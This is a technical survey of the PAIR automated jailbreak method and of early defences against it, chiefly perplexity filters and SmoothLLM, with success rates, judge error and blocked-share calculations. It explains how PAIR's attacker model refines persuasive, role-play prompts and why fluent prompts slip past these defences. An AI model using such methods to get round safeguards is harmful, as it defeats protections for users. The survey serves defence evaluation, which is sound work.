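# Defences against PAIR jailbreaks: how much they block and how much of the attack surface they cover

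## What PAIR does and how blocking it is measured

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) is an automated method for getting a large language model to answer a request that its safety rules forbid. One language model writes a persuasive message in ordinary prose, the target model replies, and the first model rewrites the message in response until the target complies. PAIR needs no access to the target model's internals, and its messages resemble the persuasion people use on one another. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023; last revised July 2024) introduced the method, and researchers have since used it widely to test defences.

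How much a defence appears to block depends heavily on how successful attacks are counted. In one recent comparison, PAIR's success rate against a single small model was 96%, 44% or 34%, depending on the procedure used to judge the model's answers.

### Safety training and two kinds of jailbreak

Language models learn from enormous collections of internet text and, without further training, can reproduce the good deal of objectionable material it contains. Developers therefore fine-tune their models to refuse harmful requests, which is commonly called safety training or alignment. This appears to work. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that public chatbots do not produce obviously inappropriate content when a user asks for it directly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce such content anyway.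 People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, usually by setting up a scenario that misled the model, and each one took considerable effort.

Automated attacks fall into two families. Token-level attacks treat the prompt as a string of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and optimise that string. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues presented in the same paper. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, typically of 20 tokens. It searches for the suffix that minimises the loss −log p(target opening | prompt), where the target opening is the beginning of a compliant answer. At each step, GCG uses the gradient of this loss to find promising single-token replacements at each position, tries several hundred of them, keeps the best one and repeats. The finished suffix usually reads as nonsense. Computing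 the gradient requires the model's internal weights, so GCG cannot run directly against a closed model, but Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on open models often worked on closed ones too.

Prompt-level attacks are written in fluent language and work by framing or persuasion, so Chao and colleagues compare them to social engineering, the use of deception to manipulate people. PAIR automates the writing of these prompts, which previously required human creativity, hand-made test cases or retraining a model on objectionable text.

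### The loop

In PAIR, an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge labels the result. The process has four steps.

1. Propose: the attacker model receives the harmful objective with general instructions and writes a candidate prompt.
2. Reply: the target model answers that prompt. It receives no record of earlier attempts.
3. Judge: the judge takes the prompt and the answer and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
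4. Refine: a 1 ends the search. After a 0, the prompt, the answer and the score go back to the attacker model, which writes a short assessment of what to improve and then a new prompt.

Chao and colleagues run 30 of these conversations in parallel, each for at most 3 rounds, so PAIR sends the target no more than 90 queries per harmful request. The conversations use three styles of persuasion: logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, and role-play, which was the most productive. They chose many short conversations because jailbreaks turned up most often on the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. Much of PAIR's success therefore probably comes from trying many different openings, and less from refining them.

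PAIR's success rate also depends on the attacker model. With Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna-13B (an open model with comparatively weak safeguards) on 88% of requests. The rate was 78% with Vicuna itself as the attacker and 69% with GPT-3.5, perhaps because GPT-3.5's own safety training interferes. In a separate test on Vicuna, removing the worked examples from the attacker's instructions lowered the rate from 93% to 76%, and removing the written assessment lowered it to 87%. The 93% is for the default configuration, which scored 88% in the main results, so a five-point gap between two PAIR figures is weak evidence of a real difference.

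PAIR is also fast and cheap. A successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents. GCG needed about 256,000 queries and 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor for one request.

### Test sets and undefended results

Three collections of harmful requests recur in this literature:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built, has 500 harmful instructions and a further 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly. Because many of its instructions are near-duplicates, researchers often use a subset of 50.
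- JailbreakBench, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful requests, of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image.

The harmless counterparts in JailbreakBench are used to measure false refusals, which are harmless requests that a defence blocks. This measurement also needs a baseline, because models refuse some of these requests without any added defence. Vicuna refused 9% of them, and Llama-2, Meta's open model of 2023, refused more than 60%.

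The table gives PAIR's results against undefended models on the JailbreakBench requests. The first two columns of figures come from the July 2024 version of the PAIR paper, which used the Llama Guard model as the judge. The last column comes from the JailbreakBench paper, which used the same attacker model and budget but had Llama-3-70B as the judge.

| Target model | Success rate, Llama Guard as judge | Average queries per success | Success rate, Llama-3-70B as judge |
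|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 69% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | not tested |
| Claude-2 | 0% | none | not tested |

The models behind these figures date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The figures still matter because most measurements of the early defences start from them. PAIR rarely succeeded against Llama-2 and the Claude models, which Chao and colleagues attribute to extensive safety fine-tuning. Defences therefore had much to block only on Vicuna, Gemini and the two GPT models.

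PAIR's success rate without a defence also depends on the test set. On the 50-request subset of AdvBench, with Vicuna as the attacker model, PAIR succeeded on 62% of requests against GPT-4 and on all of them against Vicuna.

### Success rate and blocked share

The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack succeeds. For PAIR, a request counts as a success if any one of the answers it draws passes the judge:

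attack success rate = requests with at least one answer judged a jailbreak ÷ all requests tested

This success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, so it rises with the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a formula. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, which is PAIR's budget. PAIR's attempts are not independent, since each revision builds on the previous answer, but the formula shows why a success rate means little without a stated budget.

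Plain repetition can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 in their original wording, without a jailbreak. When they asked each request once, no answer counted as a success. When they asked each one 100 times with random sampling, half of the requests produced at least one answer that their strictest procedure for this test marked as harmful. Chao and colleagues switched random sampling off in the target model, so PAIR's extra attempts helped because every prompt was different, and repeating an identical prompt would have gained little.

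To describe a defence one needs a before and an after. The blocked share is the fraction of previously successful attacks that the defence removes:

blocked share = (rate without the defence − rate with it) ÷ rate without it

In published results, SmoothLLM, an early defence that makes small random changes to the prompt, lowers PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 from 48% to 25%. The drop of 23 percentage points gives a blocked share of 48% (23 ÷ 48), which measures the defence's effect. The system's exposure to anyone who runs the attack is the remaining 25%, or one harmful request in four.

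Blocked shares become unreliable when the starting rate is low. Another early defence cut the attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 4% to 3%, a blocked share of 25% that rests on a single request. Even for GPT-4, treating the 48 original successes as a random sample gives a conventional 95% interval of about 34% to 62% for the blocked share, so this test set alone is too small to show whether the defence blocks more or less than half of those attacks.

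### Static and adaptive tests

The figure measured with the defence in place can come from two kinds of test. In a static test, researchers run the attack against the undefended model, save the prompts it finds, and replay them against the defended model. Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM this way, and the 25% above is a static result. In an adaptive test, the attack runs against the defended system and can use the system's replies to improve.

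The difference between static and adaptive tests is large for PAIR. A static test leaves the defence out of the fourth step of the loop, so the attacker model never sees a refusal that the defence caused and cannot rewrite its prompt to get around it. Chao and colleagues state in the JailbreakBench paper that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and that a proper evaluation needs attacks tailored to the specific defence. A lower bound on the success rate is an upper bound on the blocked share. A poor static result therefore counts against a defence, but a good one does not show how the defence would perform once the attacker adjusts. Running PAIR unchanged against the defended system counts as adaptive in the sense used here, although a human attacker who knew the defence could adapt further.

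### The judge

Every figure so far depends on a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a jailbreak. A judge can mark a harmless answer as a jailbreak (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues collected 100 pairs of prompts and answers based on AdvBench requests, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each pair, with 95% agreement, and six automated judges were compared against their majority vote.

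| Judge | Agreement with humans | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition (TDC) | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Rule that looks for refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, although GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often. They considered it more important to avoid calling harmless answers jailbreaks than to catch every real one, and an open model lets others reproduce the results. However, Llama Guard missed nearly half of the real jailbreaks in the sample. In a larger comparison of 300 examples for JailbreakBench, it missed 60.9%. Llama-3-70B missed 5.5% there, with 11.6% false positives, and became the benchmark's judge.

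PAIR can reach a success rate of 88% with a judge that misses 47% of jailbreaks because it keeps going until the judge returns a 1. A missed jailbreak only leads to another round, and if the misses were independent, Llama Guard would miss three real jailbreaks in a row only about one time in ten. A single false positive, however, ends the search and counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues make the general point that selecting among many answers can amplify false positives. The 4% on Llama-2 suggests that Llama Guard hardly ever flags plain refusals, at least, as jailbreaks, even with up to 90 chances per request.

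Missed jailbreaks distort the blocked share unless the judge misses the same fraction with and without the defence, in which case the error cancels out of the ratio. A static test produces the two figures differently. The figure without the defence comes from a search with many chances to find an answer that the judge flags, while the figure with the defence comes from replaying the prompts on which that search settled. If a defence only rewords a harmful answer and Llama Guard misses the new version, the attack counts as blocked. Some of a static blocked share may therefore be judge error, though how much is unclear.

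Judges also differ in what they count as success. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if it clearly attempts the harmful task, even if, for instance, its code would not run, because they want to measure safeguards separately from ability. StrongREJECT, a 2024 scoring scheme, is stricter. It scores a refusal as zero and any other answer as (s + c − 2) ÷ 8, where s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the answer is.

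Nguyen and colleagues show how much such choices can change PAIR's results. They ran it on 50 AdvBench requests with a reduced budget of three streams of three rounds and marked the answers in three ways. Against Vicuna-7B, a search for refusal phrases gave the 96% quoted at the outset, a fine-tuned classifier gave 44%, and the model Qwen3-30B, using the StrongREJECT criteria with a threshold of 0.5, gave 34%. Against Llama 2, the same three methods gave 88%, 60% and 8%. They did not test these differences for statistical significance, and Qwen3-30B was also the judge inside the PAIR loop, so its marks are not fully independent. Even so, the results vary far too much between judges for anyone to compare two defences whose developers used different ones.

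*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human-checked labels on answers from five attacks, including PAIR, and finds that their average accuracy is only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy would be higher in everyday use, because the human labelling covered only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that make up most of the output and that any decent judge labels correctly. The doubtful cases that remain are the ones that decide a close comparison between defences.

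Mazeika and colleagues found that when the judge looks for set phrases, changing the number of tokens a model may generate can shift the attack's success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the number at 512, whereas the PAIR paper and JailbreakBench use 150.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can act on the prompt, in the model or on the answer. Defences on the prompt screen, alter or rewrite the user's text before the target model receives it. Defences in the model change the target model, mostly through further training. Defences on the answer check the model's output before the user sees it. Mazeika and colleagues use "model-level defences" for changes to the model and "system-level defences" for measures around it, whether on prompts or answers. In early 2024 they described filtering as the most widely used defence in production, and recommended combining it with model-level defences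 because a jailbroken model can help to disguise its own output.

The prompt and the answer offer different evidence of a PAIR attack. The prompt is fluent and may look like ordinary fiction or a professional enquiry, so a check on it has to detect the intent behind the wording. A GCG prompt is far easier to spot because it contains a string of nonsense. The prompt's innocent appearance matters less when checking the answer, because a successful attack has to produce the harmful content in some form.

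## Defences that detect or disturb unnatural text

Two early defences exploit the nonsense in GCG prompts. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose text is more improbable than a set limit. SmoothLLM randomly changes some of the prompt's characters, which usually breaks a suffix that depends on its exact spelling. Both stop nearly all GCG attacks in static tests. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose and work through their meaning, so there is little nonsense for the filter to detect, and changing a few characters does little damage.

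### The perplexity filter

Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Random characters have a much higher perplexity than predictable prose.

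Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this measure as a defence against GCG. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench and rejected every prompt above it, so all the plain requests passed. This is acceptable because the target model should refuse plain requests itself, and the filter only has to catch what an attacker adds.

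Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of nonsense. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 50 and its 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of √(50 × 5,000) = 500, and a longer request would lower it further. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which divides the prompt into stretches of 10 tokens and rejects it if any stretch scores above the highest-scoring stretch in the plain requests.

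On five small open models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts passed the simple filter and none passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues then simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the defence by adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss, so that the search favoured suffixes that were both effective and probable. But when most suffixes passed the simple filter, the attack worked little better than the plain requests, and even the best variant passed the windowed filter only 32% of the time.

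That result depended on the search methods of 2023. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a token-level attack, based on random search, that discards any candidate a perplexity filter would reject. It succeeded against a safety-tuned Llama-2 model behind such a filter. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found a related problem with BEAST, another token-level attack. In a sample of 21 texts, BEAST raised the highest windowed perplexity in only 2 and the average in 9. Perplexity also varied so much between unattacked texts that any threshold would have produced many errors.

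Those errors affect ordinary users. Jain and colleagues ran their filters on everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection used to compare chatbots. On average, the simple filter flagged 6% of them and the windowed filter 9%, though the windowed filter's rate ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model that computed the perplexity. The researchers considered losing roughly one harmless query in ten untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences rather than rejecting them outright.

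### The N-gram version

A perplexity filter does not need a large language model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* replaces the model with a table of counts. An N-gram model predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it, and the paper uses N = 2, so each probability depends only on the preceding token:

windowed perplexity = exp[ −(1/8) × Σ log p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁) ], summed over a window of 8 tokens

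The probabilities come from counting how often one token follows another in about a trillion tokens of text. The filter rejects a prompt if any window scores above 38,276, a value chosen so that 99.9% of real text passes. This threshold is based on how many false alarms a service can tolerate, whereas Jain and colleagues based theirs on the harmful requests and measured the false alarms afterwards.

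Counting makes the filter quick to run and easy to inspect, since anyone can look up which pair of tokens caused a rejection. It also gives every target model the same limit. The filter appears to lose little by being simple. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* compared the table with a filter that used Llama-2's own probabilities and found no advantage for the language model. PAIR's average success rate in the paper was 13% both with and without the N-gram filter.

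### Why fluent prompts pass

PAIR's attacker model chooses tokens that are probable given the ones before them, and another language model trained on similar text will usually assign them high probability too. The filter's threshold is set by the most oddly worded plain request in the test set, so a PAIR prompt passes if it is less surprising than that request, as competent prose easily is. Length also helps, because a few unusual words barely change the average for a long text. A windowed filter doesn't catch these prompts either, because they contain no stretch of nonsense.

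A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because perplexity measures a prompt's form and reveals almost nothing about its intent. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows this with three short sentences scored by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, and changing the last word to "bad" raises it to 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, although the meaning stays the same. A filter strict enough to stop well-written persuasion would first reject prompts with typing errors, and would also block many well-written harmless prompts.

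The test results mostly agree with this. Chao and colleagues set the threshold in the same way on the JailbreakBench requests, and the filter lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%. It did much better on GPT-3.5, so fluent prompts do not always pass. The contrast with GCG is clearer under an even cruder defence, which deletes every word that is not in a dictionary. When Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested it in *SMOOTHLLM*, GCG's average success rate over four models fell from about 24% to 4%, while PAIR's rate did not change on any of them.

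The same division appears outside jailbreaking. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. In its tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that wrote readable text.

### How SmoothLLM works

Unlike a perplexity filter, which tries to detect nonsense text, SmoothLLM damages it. Robey and colleagues noticed that GCG's suffixes tend to fail when some of their characters are changed. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna, and randomly changing 10% of the suffix's characters could bring that below 1%. A defender does not know whether a prompt contains a suffix, or where, so SmoothLLM makes random changes across the entire prompt and does this on several copies.

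1. Copy the prompt N times.
2. In each copy, change q% of the characters at random.
3. Send every copy to the target model and collect the N answers.
4. Label each answer with a judge and take a vote. The attack wins if more than half of the answers are jailbreaks.
5. Return one answer, chosen at random from those that agree with the vote.

Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of change. A swap replaces characters at scattered positions, a patch replaces a run of consecutive characters, and an insertion adds new characters after randomly chosen existing ones. The new characters come from a set of 100 printable letters, digits and symbols.

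The fourth step places a judge inside the defence. In the GCG tests on open models, the judge was a search for refusal phrases. In the PAIR tests it was Llama Guard, which also decided whether the final answer counted as a jailbreak, so a harmful answer that it missed counted in the defence's favour in both the vote and the score. In the fifth step, if most answers are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM as defined returns one of them, even though the judge has just labelled it as harmful. A service that trusted its judge could refuse instead, but it would then rely more on checking the answers than on the random changes.

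### The vote

Let α be the probability that a single disturbed copy does not produce a jailbreak. The defence wins if at least half of the N copies fail to produce one, so the defence success probability is:

defence success probability = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With N = 10, the attack needs at least six successful copies, because a tie counts as a win for the defence. The table gives the results for several success rates, which are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

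| Chance that one disturbed copy still succeeds (1 − α) | Chance that the attack wins the vote, N = 10 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0003% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 97% |

If the attack succeeds on 5% of disturbed copies, it wins about three votes in a million. If it succeeds on 70%, it wins 85% of votes, compared with 70% if SmoothLLM sent only one disturbed copy. Voting amplifies the more common result, so extra copies help the defence only if the attack fails on most of them. At a 70% success rate, doubling the number of copies, N, to 20 raises the attack's chance of winning the vote to 95%.

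The calculation applies to one prompt at a time. An average of 70% over a test set could come from a mix of prompts that almost always survive the changes and prompts that almost never do. The vote would then let most of the first group through and stop most of the second.

### The guarantee and its assumption

To turn the formula into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues need a value for α, and they derive it from an assumption about the suffix. They write an attack prompt as a harmful request G followed by a suffix S, and call the suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed, and succeeds whenever fewer have:

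the prompt (G, S′) fails to jailbreak the model ⇔ S′ differs from S in at least k positions

Finding α is then a matter of counting. If the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, SmoothLLM replaces M = q × m characters (rounded down), and α is the probability that at least k characters in the suffix really change. For swaps:

α = Σ [ C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) ÷ C(m, M) ] × r(i), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S

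The part in square brackets is the probability that exactly i of the replaced characters lie in the suffix. The factor r(i) is the probability that at least k of those i replacements differ from the original characters, which is needed because a random replacement matches the original one time in 100. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i), which appears to be a slip because the probabilities would then not add up to one. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) uses the form given here.

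GCG's prompts for Llama-2 had an average length of 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Changing 5% of such a prompt replaces 8 characters, of which four or five fall in the suffix on average. With k = 5, this gives an α of about 0.51 and a defence success probability of about 66% for N = 10. Changing 10% replaces 16 characters, which raises α to about 0.99, and the defence almost always succeeds. The guarantee can be very strong, but it holds only for prompts that satisfy the assumption.

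PAIR prompts do not need to satisfy the assumption that changing a small number k of characters in an adversarial suffix makes the attack fail. They have no separate suffix, since the harmful request is part of the persuasive text itself. Treating the whole prompt as the suffix does not help, because people and language models can both read text with typing errors. If 5% of characters change, about 77% of five-letter words stay intact, and if 10% change, about 59% do. The scenario and the request usually remain recognisable, and there may be no small k that reliably makes the attack fail.

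Raising q further does not solve the problem. At q = 20%, Robey and colleagues found that Llama-2 sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols. A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts such a reply as a jailbreak, which also distorts the measurement. They recommend keeping q low enough for the prompt to retain its meaning. Ordinary users need this, but a PAIR prompt also depends on its meaning, so a value of q that keeps ordinary requests intelligible will usually keep PAIR's persuasion intelligible too.

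Even for GCG, the assumption is too strict. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured how success declines as more characters change, using GCG and PAIR prompts on Llama-2 and Vicuna, and conclude that the k-unstable assumption "rarely holds in practice". Success did not drop to zero at some number k. It followed a curve of the form

success rate after i changes = a × e^(−b × i) + c

where b is the speed of the decline and c is a floor that further changes do not remove. For GCG on Llama-2 with swaps, they estimated b = 0.376 and c = 0.013, so six changed characters were enough to bring the success rate below 5%. For PAIR, the decline was generally slower and the floor higher. They attribute this to the difference between an attack that needs an exact string and one that needs a meaning.

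Kumarappan and Mehrotra's replacement assumption allows for some disturbed copies that still succeed. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, a disturbed copy succeeds with probability at most ε. Multiplying the sum of the bracketed terms in the formula above by 1 − ε then gives a lower bound on α, and setting ε = 0 returns the original assumption. The new version can in principle describe PAIR, with a larger k or a larger ε. But if an attack's floor c is higher than the ε a service will accept, no k is large enough. The definition also still refers to a suffix, and they do not explain which part of a PAIR prompt counts as one.

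Another argument for SmoothLLM's security also applies mainly to GCG. The random changes and the vote leave GCG without a usable gradient, so Robey and colleagues built an approximation of the defence with a usable gradient and optimised suffixes against it. When they tried these suffixes on SmoothLLM, they worked no better than ordinary ones. But PAIR needs only the text of the answers, which SmoothLLM still returns.

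### What SmoothLLM costs

SmoothLLM sends N queries to the target model for every prompt, including harmless ones. This adds little delay, since raising N from 2 to 10 on Vicuna increased the running time per prompt only from about 3.6 to 4.2 seconds, but the model still has to process all N queries. Robey and colleagues argue that this is a small amount of computation next to GCG's roughly 256,000 queries per suffix. PAIR, however, needed on average only 10 queries for a successful attack on Vicuna, as many as SmoothLLM uses on each user's prompt when N = 10.

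SmoothLLM also reduces accuracy, because it normally returns the answer to a garbled version of the question. Robey and colleagues measured this on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. With q = 5% and N = 20, Llama-2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and to 64.3% with swaps. PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing would score 50%. Patches therefore removed about a quarter of Llama-2's margin over guessing, and swaps removed nearly half. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, Llama-2's score fell from 33.8% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

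Those figures are for 20 copies. Robey and colleagues tested PAIR with 10 copies and the same q. At that setting, Llama-2 scored 67.0% on PIQA with patches and 62.1% with swaps. Patches do less harm to ordinary answers than swaps, but they are weaker against GCG. With two copies and q = 10%, GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 39.8% with patches and 13.9% with swaps.

To recover the lost accuracy, Robey and colleagues raised the vote's threshold from one half to (N − 1)/N. They also changed the defence to return the model's answer to the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, so a harmless user then gets the same answer as without the defence. On an instruction-following test, accuracy returned to its undefended level, and PAIR and GCG succeeded about as often as under the ordinary vote.

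The rule as printed is hard to reconcile with these results. With a threshold of (N − 1)/N, the vote finds a jailbreak only if all N copies produce one. If any copy failed, the model would answer the original attack prompt, which had already worked in a static test. Success rates should then have risen well above those of the ordinary vote, so the experiments may have used a different rule. The preprint's abstract called SmoothLLM state of the art against PAIR and three other attacks. The journal version, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025), reduced this claim to "improved robustness".

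## Did the best early defences block under half of the attacks?

Even the best early defences are claimed to have stopped fewer than half of socially engineered attacks. For PAIR, whether this is true depends on the model and on which defences count as early. SmoothLLM blocked almost exactly half of the PAIR attacks on GPT-4 and at least 80% of those on GPT-3.5. On Vicuna, it blocked between 20% and 56%, depending on who measured it. Erase-and-Check, a 2023 defence that screens prompts with a classifier, stopped nearly every PAIR prompt in a static test, so the claim is false if it counts as an early defence.

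### Where the claim probably comes from

The claim that the best early defences block under half of attacks most likely comes from *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (February 2024), though this is an inference from the figures and the date. The paper proposes translating a prompt into other languages and back before the target model receives it. It describes SmoothLLM as the first defence tried against PAIR and the strongest at the time. It reports that PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was 92% without SmoothLLM and around 50% with it, which means SmoothLLM blocked about 46% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. "Under half" is a fair summary of that result, but it covers only one defence on one model.

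The paper's own defence lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna to 26%, which the paper describes as almost doubling SmoothLLM's performance. The success rate was about half of SmoothLLM's 50%, but the share of attacks blocked rose by less, from 46% to 72%. If translation counts as an early defence, the claim that the best early defences blocked under half of the attacks was out of date as soon as the paper appeared.

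Other results from the same year could have led to a similar summary. Chao and colleagues found that SmoothLLM blocked 48% of PAIR attacks on GPT-4. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested seven defences against a different persuasive attack, and the best blocked 35% on GPT-4. However, Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success by 60% on average across four models, which contradicts the claim.

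### The published results

Three papers report static tests of SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter against PAIR: the PAIR paper, the SmoothLLM paper and the JailbreakBench paper. All three use the same 100 JailbreakBench requests and the same four target models, and all three run SmoothLLM with 10 copies of each prompt.

Zeng and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench. Their Rephrase defence rewords the prompt, and Retokenize splits the prompt's words into smaller pieces. RAIN has the model assess its own text. Rand-Drop deletes random tokens, and Rand-Insert, Rand-Swap and Rand-Patch apply SmoothLLM's three kinds of random change.

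Each table entry gives the attack's success rate without the defence, the rate with it and, in brackets, the blocked share calculated from the two rates.

| Defence | Source | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against PAIR** | | | | | |
| SmoothLLM | PAIR paper | 88 → 39 (56%) | 4 → 0 (100%) | 51 → 10 (80%) | 48 → 25 (48%) |
| SmoothLLM | SmoothLLM paper | 82 → 47 (43%) | 4 → 1 (75%) | 76 → 12 (84%) | 50 → 25 (50%) |
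| SmoothLLM, raised vote threshold | SmoothLLM paper | 82 → 43 (48%) | 4 → 2 (50%) | 76 → 10 (87%) | 50 → 25 (50%) |
| SmoothLLM | JailbreakBench paper | 69 → 55 (20%) | 0 → 0 (none) | 71 → 5 (93%) | 34 → 19 (44%) |
| SmoothLLM | *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* | 92 → about 50 (46%) | not given | not given | not given |
| Perplexity filter | PAIR paper | 88 → 81 (8%) | 4 → 3 (25%) | 51 → 17 (67%) | 48 → 40 (17%) |
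| Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM paper | 82 → 81 (1%) | 4 → 4 (0%) | 76 → 15 (80%) | 50 → 43 (14%) |
| Perplexity filter | JailbreakBench paper | 69 → 69 (0%) | 0 → 0 (none) | 71 → 17 (76%) | 34 → 30 (12%) |
| **Against persuasive prompts** | | | | | |
| Rephrase | Zeng and colleagues | not tested | 92 → 34 (63%) | 94 → 58 (38%) | 92 → 60 (35%) |
| Retokenize | Zeng and colleagues | not tested | 92 → 24 (74%) | 94 → 62 (34%) | 92 → 76 (17%) |
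| RAIN | Zeng and colleagues | not tested | 92 → 60 (35%) | 94 → 70 (26%) | 92 → 88 (4%) |
| Rand-Drop | Zeng and colleagues | not tested | 92 → 82 (11%) | 94 → 84 (11%) | 92 → 80 (13%) |
| Rand-Insert | Zeng and colleagues | not tested | 92 → 92 (0%) | 94 → 88 (6%) | 92 → 86 (7%) |
| Rand-Swap | Zeng and colleagues | not tested | 92 → 92 (0%) | 94 → 76 (19%) | 92 → 80 (13%) |
| Rand-Patch | Zeng and colleagues | not tested | 92 → 92 (0%) | 94 → 86 (9%) | 92 → 84 (9%) |

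SmoothLLM blocked a larger share of PAIR attacks than the perplexity filter on every model that PAIR could jailbreak. On GPT-4, its three main results are 44%, 48% and 50% of attacks blocked. The 44% comes from 34 successful attacks and has a 95% interval of about 27% to 61%, so the true rate could be above or below half. Combining the three results would add little certainty, because all three papers used the same 100 requests. The GPT-3.5 results are much clearer, because even the lowest, 80%, has an interval of about 70% to 91%.

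Chao and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 by 88%, but a fall from 51% to 10%, the rates they give, is a reduction of 80%. This is probably a misprint, because every other reduction in the table matches its rates. The error could be in the 88% or the 10%, since a remaining rate of 6% would give a reduction of 88%. Either way, SmoothLLM blocked more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so the claim fails on GPT-3.5.

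The Llama-2 results for PAIR rest on at most four successful attacks and carry almost no weight.

### How much of the average comes from GPT-3.5

Robey and colleagues calculated their 60% reduction by averaging PAIR's success rates over the four models. SmoothLLM lowered the average from 53% to 21.25%. The perplexity filter, the next best defence, lowered it to 35.75%, which is the 32% reduction they report. This method gives more weight to the models on which PAIR succeeded most often.

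SmoothLLM reduced the number of successful attacks by 127 across the four models, and half of that reduction (64) was on GPT-3.5. Without GPT-3.5, the share of attacks SmoothLLM blocked falls from 60% to 46%. GPT-3.5 accounts for even more of the perplexity filter's total, with 61 of the 69 attacks it stopped. On the other three models together, the filter blocked 6% of attacks.

The same calculation gives different answers for the other two papers. Leaving out GPT-3.5 lowers the overall share of attacks that SmoothLLM blocks from 55% to 28% in the JailbreakBench results, but from 61% to 54% in the PAIR paper, which is still above half. Averaging over models therefore cannot settle whether the claim is true, because the result depends on which models and which paper one chooses.

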